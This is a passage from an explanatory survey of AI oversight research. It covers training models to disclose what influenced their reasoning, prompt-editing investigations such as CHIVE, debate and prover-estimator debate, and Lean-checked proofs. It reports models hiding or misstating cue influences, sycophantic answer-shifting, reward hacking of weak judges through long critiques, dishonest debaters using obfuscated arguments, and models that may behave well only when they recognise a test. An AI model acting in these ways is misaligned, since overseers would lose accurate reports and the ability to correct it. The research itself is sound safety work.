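Accuracy would be a poor measure of success. If cues change 35% of answers, a simulator that always predicts "no change" is right 65% of the time and never detects a cue's influence. Hase and Potts instead use the G-mean:

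G-mean = √(recall × specificity).

Recall is the share of cue-influenced answers that the simulator identifies. Specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers for which it correctly predicts "no change". With a recall of 45% and a specificity of 80%, the G-mean is √(0.45 × 0.80) = 0.60. The simulator that always predicts "no change" has a recall of zero, so its G-mean is also zero.

Training raised the G-mean by about 35 points on MMLU and by 31 to 48 points on four other sets of questions. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms on fewer than 3% of uninfluenced answers. Predictions made without the reasoning stayed about as accurate as before, so the improvement came from what the model wrote. Telling a model about the test without training it raised the G-mean by only 11 points, compared with 36 from training.

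One user asked whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut that their husband had been saving, and added that they thought it was fine. This opinion changed gpt-oss-120b's answer. Before training, the model reasoned that the act was minor and did not mention the user's opinion as a reason. After training, it first argued that the act was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gave the same answer as before. The method rewards a model for reporting an influence, not for resisting it, but the report would at least let an overseer know to ignore the answer.

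Ordinary reinforcement learning, which only chooses among reasoning the model has written unprompted, took over ten hours to reach a G-mean that training with rewriting reached in two. It also lengthened the reasoning from an average of 137 words to 187, while rewriting left the length almost unchanged. On cues that had not appeared in training, the G-mean was 81% with rewriting and about 67% without it.

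### What the training did not improve

The gains almost disappeared when there was no planted cue. A language model wrote varied counterfactuals for these experiments, for example by asking for the least likely option instead of the most likely. Hase and Potts kept only those on which the simulator and the model disagreed about the correct answer, so that the simulator could not succeed just by solving the task. Training improved the simulator's accuracy by about two points. On two of the four sets of questions, this gain came from changes in the model's answers rather than its reasoning. There was no gain on MMLU.

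A further experiment suggests why. Hase and Potts moved the cue from the original question to the counterfactual, so the model had to explain in advance how a cue would affect it. The model had to guess which cue to discuss, and often guessed wrong. When a question contains a planted cue, a model can learn to check for that kind of cue and report its effect. But an ordinary question could be changed in almost any way, and nothing in it indicates which change the reader will ask about.

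Cues that argue against an answer were also difficult. An example is a comment that marks an option as incorrect and says not to show this to the model. Such cues changed Qwen3-235B's answers on 18% of questions, nearly as often as cues in favour of an answer (22%). Training on cues in favour raised the G-mean from 34% to 72%, but training directly on cues against raised it only from 53% to 57%. The model learned the training examples perfectly but did not apply what it had learned to new questions. Hase and Potts note that language models have long had trouble with negation, but they don't know whether that is the cause.

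The gains from other training methods have only sometimes carried over to new settings. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, removed each word of a text in turn to find the one that most affected a model's judgment, then trained the model to name that word. On one task, the share of explanations naming a word whose removal changed the model's answer rose from 14.0% to 25.5%. Models trained on one style of explanation also improved at others. Cheah (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained models to disclose the effect of randomly inserted words. This made one model somewhat better at disclosing the effect of a user's opinion, but did not help another. Training on users' opinions did not make either model better at disclosing the effect of inserted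 words.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) uses a more general reward, the agreement between a model's description of its behaviour and what it does. For instance, a model that describes itself as refusing to write discriminatory text should refuse when asked to write some. A model can also raise this reward by changing its behaviour to fit its description. That might be welcome, but it would not show that the model could accurately describe its earlier behaviour.

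### Finding causes by editing prompts

In real use nobody knows in advance what influenced a model. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that looks for influences in ordinary conversations. It works in four steps:

1. The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, 30 times each.
2. A second model reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
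3. An investigating model proposes causes and tests them with 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt, collects new answers, and counts how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. An independent model judges how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, a user asked Google's model Gemma to explain a program containing this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
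  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

Given 10 and 2, the function picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so the result is from 2 to 11. Gemma usually worked through these steps correctly but then gave the range as 2 to 9. The investigating model tried several edits.

| Prompt | Answers with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| Original | 87% |
| Function shown without the rest of the program | 93% |
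| Comment added to explain what "max" and "min" do | 73% |
| "max" and "min" renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| "max" and "min" renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |

The names had misled Gemma. The experiments also ruled out the rest of the program as the cause, though a reader of Gemma's answer might well have suspected it. Such an investigation costs about one or two dollars.

Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that a certain edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. They did not treat the written explanations as correct, because many were probably incomplete or partly wrong.

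### Three interpretability tools that gave no uplift

Karvonen and colleagues first used these claims to test tools that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. One tool answers questions about the activations, another describes them in sentences, and a third breaks them down into labelled features. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true, with or without one of the tools.

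The score was the chance that Opus gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5. For claims about Gemma, Opus scored 0.814 from the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools. GPT-5.5 also did no better with the tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did clearly worse with two of them.

The tools did change Opus's predictions. With the tool that writes descriptions, its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. Its ability to tell true claims from false ones, measured by d′, hardly changed (about 1.26 without the tool and 1.21 with it). Opus mainly became more likely to predict that an edit would make no difference.

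The descriptions mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but said that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. In an earlier run, Gemma had looked up a streaming channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The tool's descriptions referred to famous streamers, of whom xQc is one, so Opus concluded that changing the default setting would have no effect. Opus had predicted correctly without the tool.

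The same kinds of tool have helped in experiments where researchers trained a model to hide a secret or an odd habit. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such training leaves unusual content in the activations, which stands out because nothing in the prompt explains it. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt, so nothing looks out of place. Their test only allowed tools to read activations, so it doesn't rule out methods that change them.

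### Training a model to predict itself and to explain itself

The claims can also be used for training. Karvonen and colleagues showed Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B their own past conversations and asked whether a particular edit would have changed what the model did. They trained each model on about 40,000 of these yes-or-no questions.

Both models became much better at predicting the effects of edits in new investigations, including ones based on a different source of conversations. They scored about as well as Opus 4.8 did when it read the same conversations. They also improved at judging whether planted cues had influenced them, although their training had not targeted such cues. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also trained models to report on themselves in several kinds of task, and found that reinforcement learning helped the skill generalize.

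Even after training, the larger model rarely reported that a cue had influenced it. When a user's opinion had changed its answer, it reported this 11% of the time, compared with 82% for the smaller model. Their G-means were about 0.33 and 0.86, respectively. The larger model gave "yes" a higher probability when a cue had influenced it, but seldom high enough for it to answer "yes".

This skill does not seem to depend on introspection. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama on claims about Qwen, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did after the same training, and Qwen likewise predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did. The models had apparently learned general facts about each other's behaviour. Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found that models' own explanations contained extra information, but the tasks were very different.

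Training a model to describe its behaviour can also change that behaviour, so the training data end up describing an earlier version of the model. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that a model's explanations can change along with its behaviour, even though the training data describe the old behaviour. In one run, Karvonen and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by penalising changes in how the model wrote ordinary text. This kept its behaviour nearly the same but did not improve its predictions.

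An overseer usually needs an explanation more than a prediction, because someone must think of the right edit before a model can predict its effect. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also trained models to write explanations like those from the investigations, listing causes and the experiments that supported each. They then tested whether these explanations helped five simulators, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, predict the effects of edits.

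Explanations by the untrained models did not make the simulators more accurate. Explanations by the trained models helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate. The trained models confidently named specific causes and edits, and were often wrong. The reports used in training contained results from real experiments, such as an error rate that fell from 87% to 3%. A model that writes such a report about a new conversation has run no experiments, so it can only guess the results.

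A simple calculation shows why the same explanations can help one reader and harm another. Suppose a reader follows the explanation in a share w of cases, whether or not it is right, and otherwise relies on their own judgment. Then

accuracy after reading = (1 − w) × reader's own accuracy + w × explanation's accuracy.

Suppose w is 0.5 and the explanation points to the right prediction 65% of the time. A reader who would be right 55% of the time without the explanation improves to 60%, but one who would be right 75% of the time falls to 70%. The stronger reader can avoid this loss only by recognising which explanations are wrong, which is difficult when they are confident and specific. If developers used only a weak simulator as the proxy reader, training would reward explanations that mislead more capable overseers.

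After training, the smaller model's explanations barely depended on whether a planted cue had changed its answer. It gave the user's opinion as the reason for its answer in 84% of cases where that opinion had changed the answer, and in 82% of cases where it had not. It had learned to name a likely cause without learning to tell when that cause was real. The larger model did better, naming the user's opinion in 61% of cases where it had changed the answer and 31% where it had not.

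Someone can still test these explanations, which gives them an advantage over a vague account. If a model's explanation is that it would have given the right range if the parameters were called "a" and "b", the overseer's software can rename them and run the model again. Such explanations are best treated as suggestions for experiments, and the overseer should see the results along with the model's text.

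### What a reader who can predict the model may not know

A reader can predict a model's answer without knowing whether it is right. Suppose a reviewer learns that a model attributes double charges to a database collision whenever two orders arrive within a second of each other. The reviewer could predict that diagnosis every time without knowing what causes double charges. A reviewer who also understood how retries can cause them would see when the model's diagnosis is likely to be wrong, and could check those cases first. An overseer therefore needs explanations of the task as well as of the model.

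A reader can also predict correctly for the wrong reason. Karvonen and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a list of 14 television shows and asked it to choose two for a story. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and in its reasoning it gave the show's popularity as the reason. A reader who believed this would have predicted the choice correctly as long as the show stayed first in the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 attempts. Correct predictions are evidence that an explanation is faithful only if the test includes cases where the stated reason and other likely reasons lead to different predictions.

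Sometimes the reasoning contains nothing false but omits the most important point. A user asked for an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator, and the same model wrote about a peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 attempts. In 27 of the 30, its reasoning did not mention how it would portray him. When the researchers gave the president a fictional name, the peace-seeking version appeared only 3 times, so the model's knowledge of the real Wilson had outweighed the request.

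A single wrong prediction doesn't prove that an explanation was unfaithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, and that asking it for an explanation can itself affect its answers. Running each version 30 times, as Karvonen and colleagues did, largely solves this problem but takes far more compute.

The hardest cases are those where nobody can make the edit needed to check an explanation by running the model again. For example, an overseer may want to know whether a model behaved well only because it recognised that it was in a test. Removing one obvious sign of a test may leave others, and the model may never mention its suspicion. Karvonen and colleagues regard their experiments, where explanations can be checked, as a substitute for such cases. If a method of explanation fails in these experiments,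 there is little reason to trust it in the harder cases.

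## Debate between two models before a judge

When an overseer has no good way to check a model's explanation, a second model can argue against it. In AI safety research, debate means that two models argue against each other before a judge, either a person or a weaker model. The debates in this section are about tasks, not about why a model behaved as it did.

### The game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the following game:

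1. Two models see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

Suppose one model argues that a shop charged customers twice because two orders conflicted in the database. The other model cites a customer who was charged twice at four in the morning, when the database held only one order. The judge can confirm this from the logs without knowing how the program works, and the first model loses the debate unless it can explain that case.

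A debate can be short because it follows only one line of argument. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice, the first debater, says there are 78,498 primes below a million and gives a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, either her addition is wrong or one of the two counts is. Bob, her opponent, names the faulty half, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check Alice's addition and whether that number is prime.

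In the notation of complexity theory, let H be a check that the judge can do quickly and q the question. A model that explains its answer once needs an explanation x that passes the check H(q, x). In a debate with one reply, Alice wins only if

there is an x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) accepts.

Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, since real models do not debate perfectly and human judges are not algorithms.

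They also ran a small experiment in which the judge, an image classifier, had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing them, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. The honest player's win rate fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to a false digit at the start.

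### Why opposition might help

Approval training rewards a model for persuading a judge who hears from no one else. Suppose the judge's impression of an answer is the sum of the evidence for it, e, and the speaker's persuasive skill, s. Training a single speaker can raise s for wrong answers as well as right ones. In a debate, the judge compares e₁ + s₁ with e₂ + s₂. If the debaters are equally skilled, s₁ and s₂ cancel out and only the difference in evidence remains. Skill can also be useful to the judge, because a debater can win by finding a flaw in the other's argument and pointing it out.

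Debate works only if exposing an error is easier than hiding it. Irving and colleagues claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that only experiments can show where this holds. Using the same model for both sides gives them equal general ability, but a false answer may still have an advantage, for example if the judge already believes it.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer they assign and the judge can often ask it questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, so a judge would score 50% by always believing the model. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes consultancy as a stand-in for reinforcement learning from human feedback. It is a pessimistic stand-in, because most models in use are right more than half the time and nobody instructs them to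 defend wrong answers.

### Early experiments

Early results depended on whether the debaters knew something the judge did not. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not significantly help people answer questions about a story. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used longer debates between people, hid the story from the judge and let the debaters quote from it. Judges did better with these debates than under consultancy. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between models also helped when the story was hidden, and that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive.

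When the text is hidden, the judge depends on the debaters for evidence, so part of debate's benefit may come from the passages they quote. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate with judges weaker than the debaters, including on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. On those tasks, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

### Claims about COVID-19

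Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested people who already had opinions about COVID-19, 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether specific claims were true, such as whether cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. They judged each claim once, spent three rounds with two debaters or one consultant, and then judged it again. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with scientific sources to cite. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultant sessions.

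| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |

Mainstream judges were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Sceptics were 4.7 points more accurate, which could easily be due to chance (p = .2). Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The groups differed because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate.

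In the published figures, people ended up agreeing with about 84% of lone consultants who argued for the truth and 63% of those who argued for a falsehood. If people had responded the same way to consultants who were right more than about 70% of the time, consultancy would have produced more accurate verdicts than debate. Debate's ten-point advantage therefore depends on how often the consultant is wrong. Debate is more clearly useful for catching errors, since judges were wrong after about 30% of debates but after 63% of sessions with a mistaken consultant.

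Debate also made judges' confidence more accurate than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 if the judge was right and 0 if not. Lower is better, and someone who always says "50%" scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate. After consultancy they scored 0.335, which is worse than if they had always said "50%".

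### A test on related questions

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for assigned statements, one true and one false, over three rounds. Unlike the judges in the COVID-19 study, each person saw only one debate or consultancy.

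Some people answered the same question before and after a debate. Others answered a different question on the same topic afterwards. Someone in the second group could, for example, read a debate about whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them, and then have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight.

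| Condition | People | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, same question | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, same question | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, different question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |

The debate group's gain of 16.3 points on the same question was statistically significant (p = .028). Most of it came from people who began with a false belief about the topic, whose accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. However, the debate group started ten points below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. A score of 57.6% from 92 people is also not clearly better than guessing. Consultancy raised people's confidence by 16 points while their accuracy fell slightly.

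The second question differed from the one debated, so this experiment included a form of transfer test, which the COVID-19 study did not. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit of debate appears to carry over, because people scored about as well on the second question as on the first. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so a large loss is also possible. The score of 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing. No group answered the second question without having read a debate, so the experiment can't show whether reading one improved people's answers to it.

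The second question was also a narrow test, because Carro and colleagues designed the statements so that the true ones all followed from one general fact, such as the existence of supersonic aircraft. A reader who had learned that fact could answer the second question without having become any better at judging arguments.

Debate helped model judges less reliably than human judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% as a judge, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that many of the models had little to gain because they already knew the facts. In the COVID-19 study, however, models instructed to imitate the human judges reached 78.5%, compared with 70.1% for the people they were imitating. Neither result supports using a model as a proxy for a human judge without checking it against people.

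### When a critic helps a weaker model

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a model judge. They used programming problems and puzzles with coloured grids, and hid nothing from the judge. A proposer wrote a solution and argued for it, and in debate a critic also said whether it agreed. In their version of consultancy, the proposer chose its own answer, so it was not forced to defend an error.

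They scored judges by how well they identified both correct and incorrect solutions. For each of the two classes,

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses),

and the final score, macro-F1, is the average of the two. If 90 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything has a macro-F1 of only about 0.47.

Elasky and colleagues also read samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself.

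| Debater and judge | Gain from debate over consultancy (points of macro-F1) | Judge checked for itself, consultancy | Judge checked for itself, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
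| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. The share of wrong solutions these judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the critic's opinion. With five pairs, these conditions are hard to distinguish from general ability. In a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues add mathematics problems and describe the condition as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

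Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the rebuttals changed at most 6% of verdicts in the pairs that benefited. Replacing the critic with a second proposer did not help in the two pairs where this was tried, so the gain did not come simply from using more computation. An overseer with thirty changes to approve may therefore make better use of their time by reading one independent criticism of each than by reading a full debate, although this experiment did not test people.

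### Training models to debate

In all three of these studies, researchers instructed models to debate but did not train them to. Training could make debaters more informative or better at fooling the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), trained a Gemini model on hard mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model without access to the correct answers as the judge. In one version, the model wrote solutions and earned a reward when the judge accepted them. In the other, it also played a critic that argued against each solution and earned a reward of 1 − r when the solution earned r.

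Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. With a critic, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth stayed roughly steady for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with a critic, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The stability matters more in practice than the higher peak, because developers who lack correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

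These results required limiting each criticism to 150 words. In preliminary runs without this limit, the critic wrote longer and longer messages and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to this kind of exploitation by default. The limit also stops the critic from explaining a subtle flaw at length, so they would prefer a less restrictive remedy.

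### Better verdicts and better judges

Researchers have shown that debate can improve verdicts, but not yet that it improves understanding. In the COVID-19 study, people judged the same claim again rather than a new one. Elasky et al. and Kenton et al. used model judges, which carried nothing over from one problem to the next. Carro et al. asked a new question, but their result was inconclusive.

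A judge could easily reach the right verdict without understanding the answer, because the game requires so little of the judge. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow their dispute to whether one statement follows from three others about "free functors" and "left adjoints". A judge who knows basic logic can rule correctly without knowing what the terms mean. Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy, and they doubted whether people could judge this way reliably. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* expresses a more ambitious hope, that every answer we rely on will rest on cases where a person fully understood why the answer was correct.

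Researchers could test whether debate teaches its judges anything by adding a third group to a transfer test like the one for the note about double charges. One group of reviewers would study only the faulty program, another would also read a one-sided note, and the third would read a debate about the cause. Some of the new cases should involve a real database collision, to identify reviewers who had learned only that the collision argument lost. If the debate group had a higher d′ than both other groups, debate would have taught them something that neither private study nor a one-sided explanation did.

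Such a trial would have to be larger than the existing ones. It would need about 640 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50.6% to 58.4% if each person judged one repair. If each person judged ten, and two judgments by the same person had a correlation of 0.1, about 120 per group would be enough.

An easier first step would be to reanalyze the COVID-19 data. Each person judged several claims and gave a first verdict on each before getting any help. If debate made people better judges, their first verdicts should have improved from one claim to the next, and by more than those of people who saw consultants.

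### Arguments too large to pin down

In the prime-counting debate, Bob could win because he knew which of Alice's counts was wrong. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often avoid being caught this way. In their experiments, people debated physics questions, and some built long arguments that contained a fatal error but gave the opponent no practical way to find it. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments.

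Suppose the debate is about whether a 600-digit number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that it is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, and no published method can find them in a reasonable time. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the integers from 2 up to the number's square root into 100 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these 100 claims is false. Bob knows this but doesn't know which one, so he has a 1% chance of choosing the right range. Alice then divides the range he chooses into 100 more, and after three rounds the chance that he has chosen correctly every time is one in a million.

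When Bob fails to find an error, the judge can't tell whether there is one. Ruling for Alice would reward her false argument, but ruling against her whenever an argument is too long to check would also reject true ones. Making Bob as capable as Alice doesn't solve this, because neither of them can find the error.

One response is to make debaters write out their complete argument in a form that people could judge. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates of this kind in which an honest debater can always win with a manageable amount of computation. But for a large change to a program, the debater would have to document how and why every part works.

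### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task from finding the error to estimating how likely each part of the argument is to be true.

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her argument into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the claims, including how they depend on one another.
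3. Alice picks one claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
4. She breaks that claim into smaller ones, and the process repeats until a claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

Let the direction be 1 if Alice says "too low", −1 if she says "too high" and 0 if she says "about right". Apart from a scaling factor that grows each round, she earns

direction × (outcome − Bob's probability),

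and Bob loses the same amount. In the last round, the outcome is the person's judgment, 1 for true and 0 for false. In earlier rounds it comes from Bob's probabilities for the next set of claims, so Alice earns a reward by predicting where his estimates will contradict each other.

In the example of the 600-digit number, Bob says that each range has a 99% chance of containing no factor, but that exactly one of them does. He therefore gives Alice's conclusion a probability of zero. To profit, Alice must show that one of his estimates is wrong. Suppose she picks a range at random and says that 99% is too low. If we score that claim directly, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, for an average of

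0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

Alice can't do better unless she knows where the factor is, so her ignorance no longer helps her.

To win, an honest Alice must be able to correctly answer every smaller claim she relies on, and her argument must be stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being changed from its true value, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing.

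For example, suppose that 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most of the studies do. To remove the majority, someone would have to overturn ten of the 40. If they choose the ten at random, each of the 40 has a 1/4 chance of being overturned, and the conclusion fails every time, so ρ is 4. But if an argument has 40 steps that must all be correct, overturning one at random is enough to make it fail. Each step then has only a 1/40 chance of being overturned, so ρ is 40.

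Bob can defeat the second kind of argument by doubting every step a little, even when all of them are true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because a dishonest Alice can lose even if her argument is unstable. The method therefore rejects some true arguments to avoid accepting false ones. They suggest using computer-checked proofs for mathematics, where arguments often depend on every step, and keeping debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. An engineer could likewise make the case for a repair more stable with several overlapping tests.

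The guarantee has other limits. If d is the number of rounds of breaking claims down, an honest Alice can expect to earn at least

1 / ρ^(d+1).

With ρ at 4 and three rounds, that is 1/256, so training has to detect a small difference in reward. The proof also allows Bob computation that grows very quickly with the number of claims in each round. Going from five claims to ten multiplies it by about 65,000. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but it constructs him using the true answers, so training would have to find him another way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised the paper in July 2026 after finding that an earlier definition of stability had made the main theorem wrong.

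In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built the first complete version of this game with language models and reinforcement learning, using questions about long texts. They report problems with the incentives, even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

Even if training succeeded, the overseer would see very little of the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a dispute about a large change to a program, where the answer depends on which version of a library the company is running. A person can look that up and give the right verdict without reading the change, but would learn hardly anything about the program that would help with the next dispute.

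## Turning machine-made proofs into prose that people can learn from

The judge of a debate about a mathematical proof may rule correctly without learning anything. A computer can judge better, because it can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, but checking the steps doesn't show anyone why the theorem is true. Truth is therefore easier to separate from understanding in mathematics than in other fields. The explanations in this section are all about tasks, specifically why a theorem holds.

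### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A person or a model writes a proof as a series of instructions called tactics. After each one, Lean updates the proof state, which lists the available facts and the goal that remains. Lean turns the tactics into a complete proof in which every step applies a basic rule of logic, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from Lean's axioms. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

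Writing a proof for Lean can also improve the author's own understanding. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Fukui (2026), a forensic psychiatrist, describes a failed attempt to prove that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A sixty-page manuscript showed that an expression was not the square of any polynomial, but the argument needed the expression never to equal a square number. The first condition does not guarantee the second, since t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial but equals 1, a square number, when t is 0. The manuscript had assumed the second condition, and Lean required Fukui to write it down as a separate claim.

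### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 78,498 prime numbers below a million, and a standard formula estimates about 78,628. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error in this estimate never grows much faster than the square root of the number we count up to. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the zeta function, which encodes the primes, equals zero only at points on a single line, apart from some known exceptions.

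On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, accompanied by a four-page note instead of a paper. According to Fukui, Alpöge had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument and thought it wrong to post an enormous, unreadable document. Claude had produced such a document, more than 250,000 pages long, whose first theorem began with the observation that a number other than ½ is either greater or less than ½.

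A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The certificate rests on four findings:

1. The formal statement is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same proof file.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
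4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

The first finding depended on people who understood the subject. Lean assigns every function a value at every point, even where mathematicians leave it undefined, as they do for the zeta function at 1. Fukui recounts that Buzzard and Ellenberg noticed that an early version of the formal statement would have been trivially false if Lean's value at 1 had happened to be zero. The value turned out to be about −0.98, and the current statement excludes the point anyway. A kernel can't detect a problem like this because it only checks whether a proof establishes the statement it receives.

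Mathematicians began working on an explanation at once. Within two days, Rubinstein (2026) had posted *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a 265-page working guide written with three AI systems. The guide reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses but does not fully prove any of them.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, maps the argument in 14 components linked to the Lean code. In outline, the argument first establishes a one-sided limit on certain sums over primes, then shows that a zero to the right of Riemann's line would break this limit, and finally uses a symmetry to extend the result to the other side. A reader can follow this outline without knowing why the limit holds, which is the hard part.

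Fukui reports that on 24 November Anurag Sahay, Will Sawin and Lior Silberman proposed a Polymath project, an open collaboration among mathematicians. One of its goals is a proof that people can read. The next day, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a Lean proof about 150 times shorter than the original. Fukui quotes its page: "No mathematician has read it through".

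### From formal steps to sentences

A small theorem shows what a translator from Lean into prose has to do. If we multiply four consecutive whole numbers and add 1, the result is always a perfect square. For example, 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 + 1 = 25. With p standing for n(n + 3), a Lean proof might look like this:

```
theorem four_in_a_row (n p : Int) (hp : p = n * (n + 3)) :
    n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) * (n + 3) + 1 = (p + 1) ^ 2 := by
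  have h1 : (n + 1) * (n + 2) = p + 2 := by
    rw [hp]; ring
  have h2 : n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) * (n + 3) = p * (p + 2) := by
    rw [← h1, hp]; ring
  have h3 : p * (p + 2) + 1 = (p + 1) ^ 2 := by ring
  rw [h2, h3]
```

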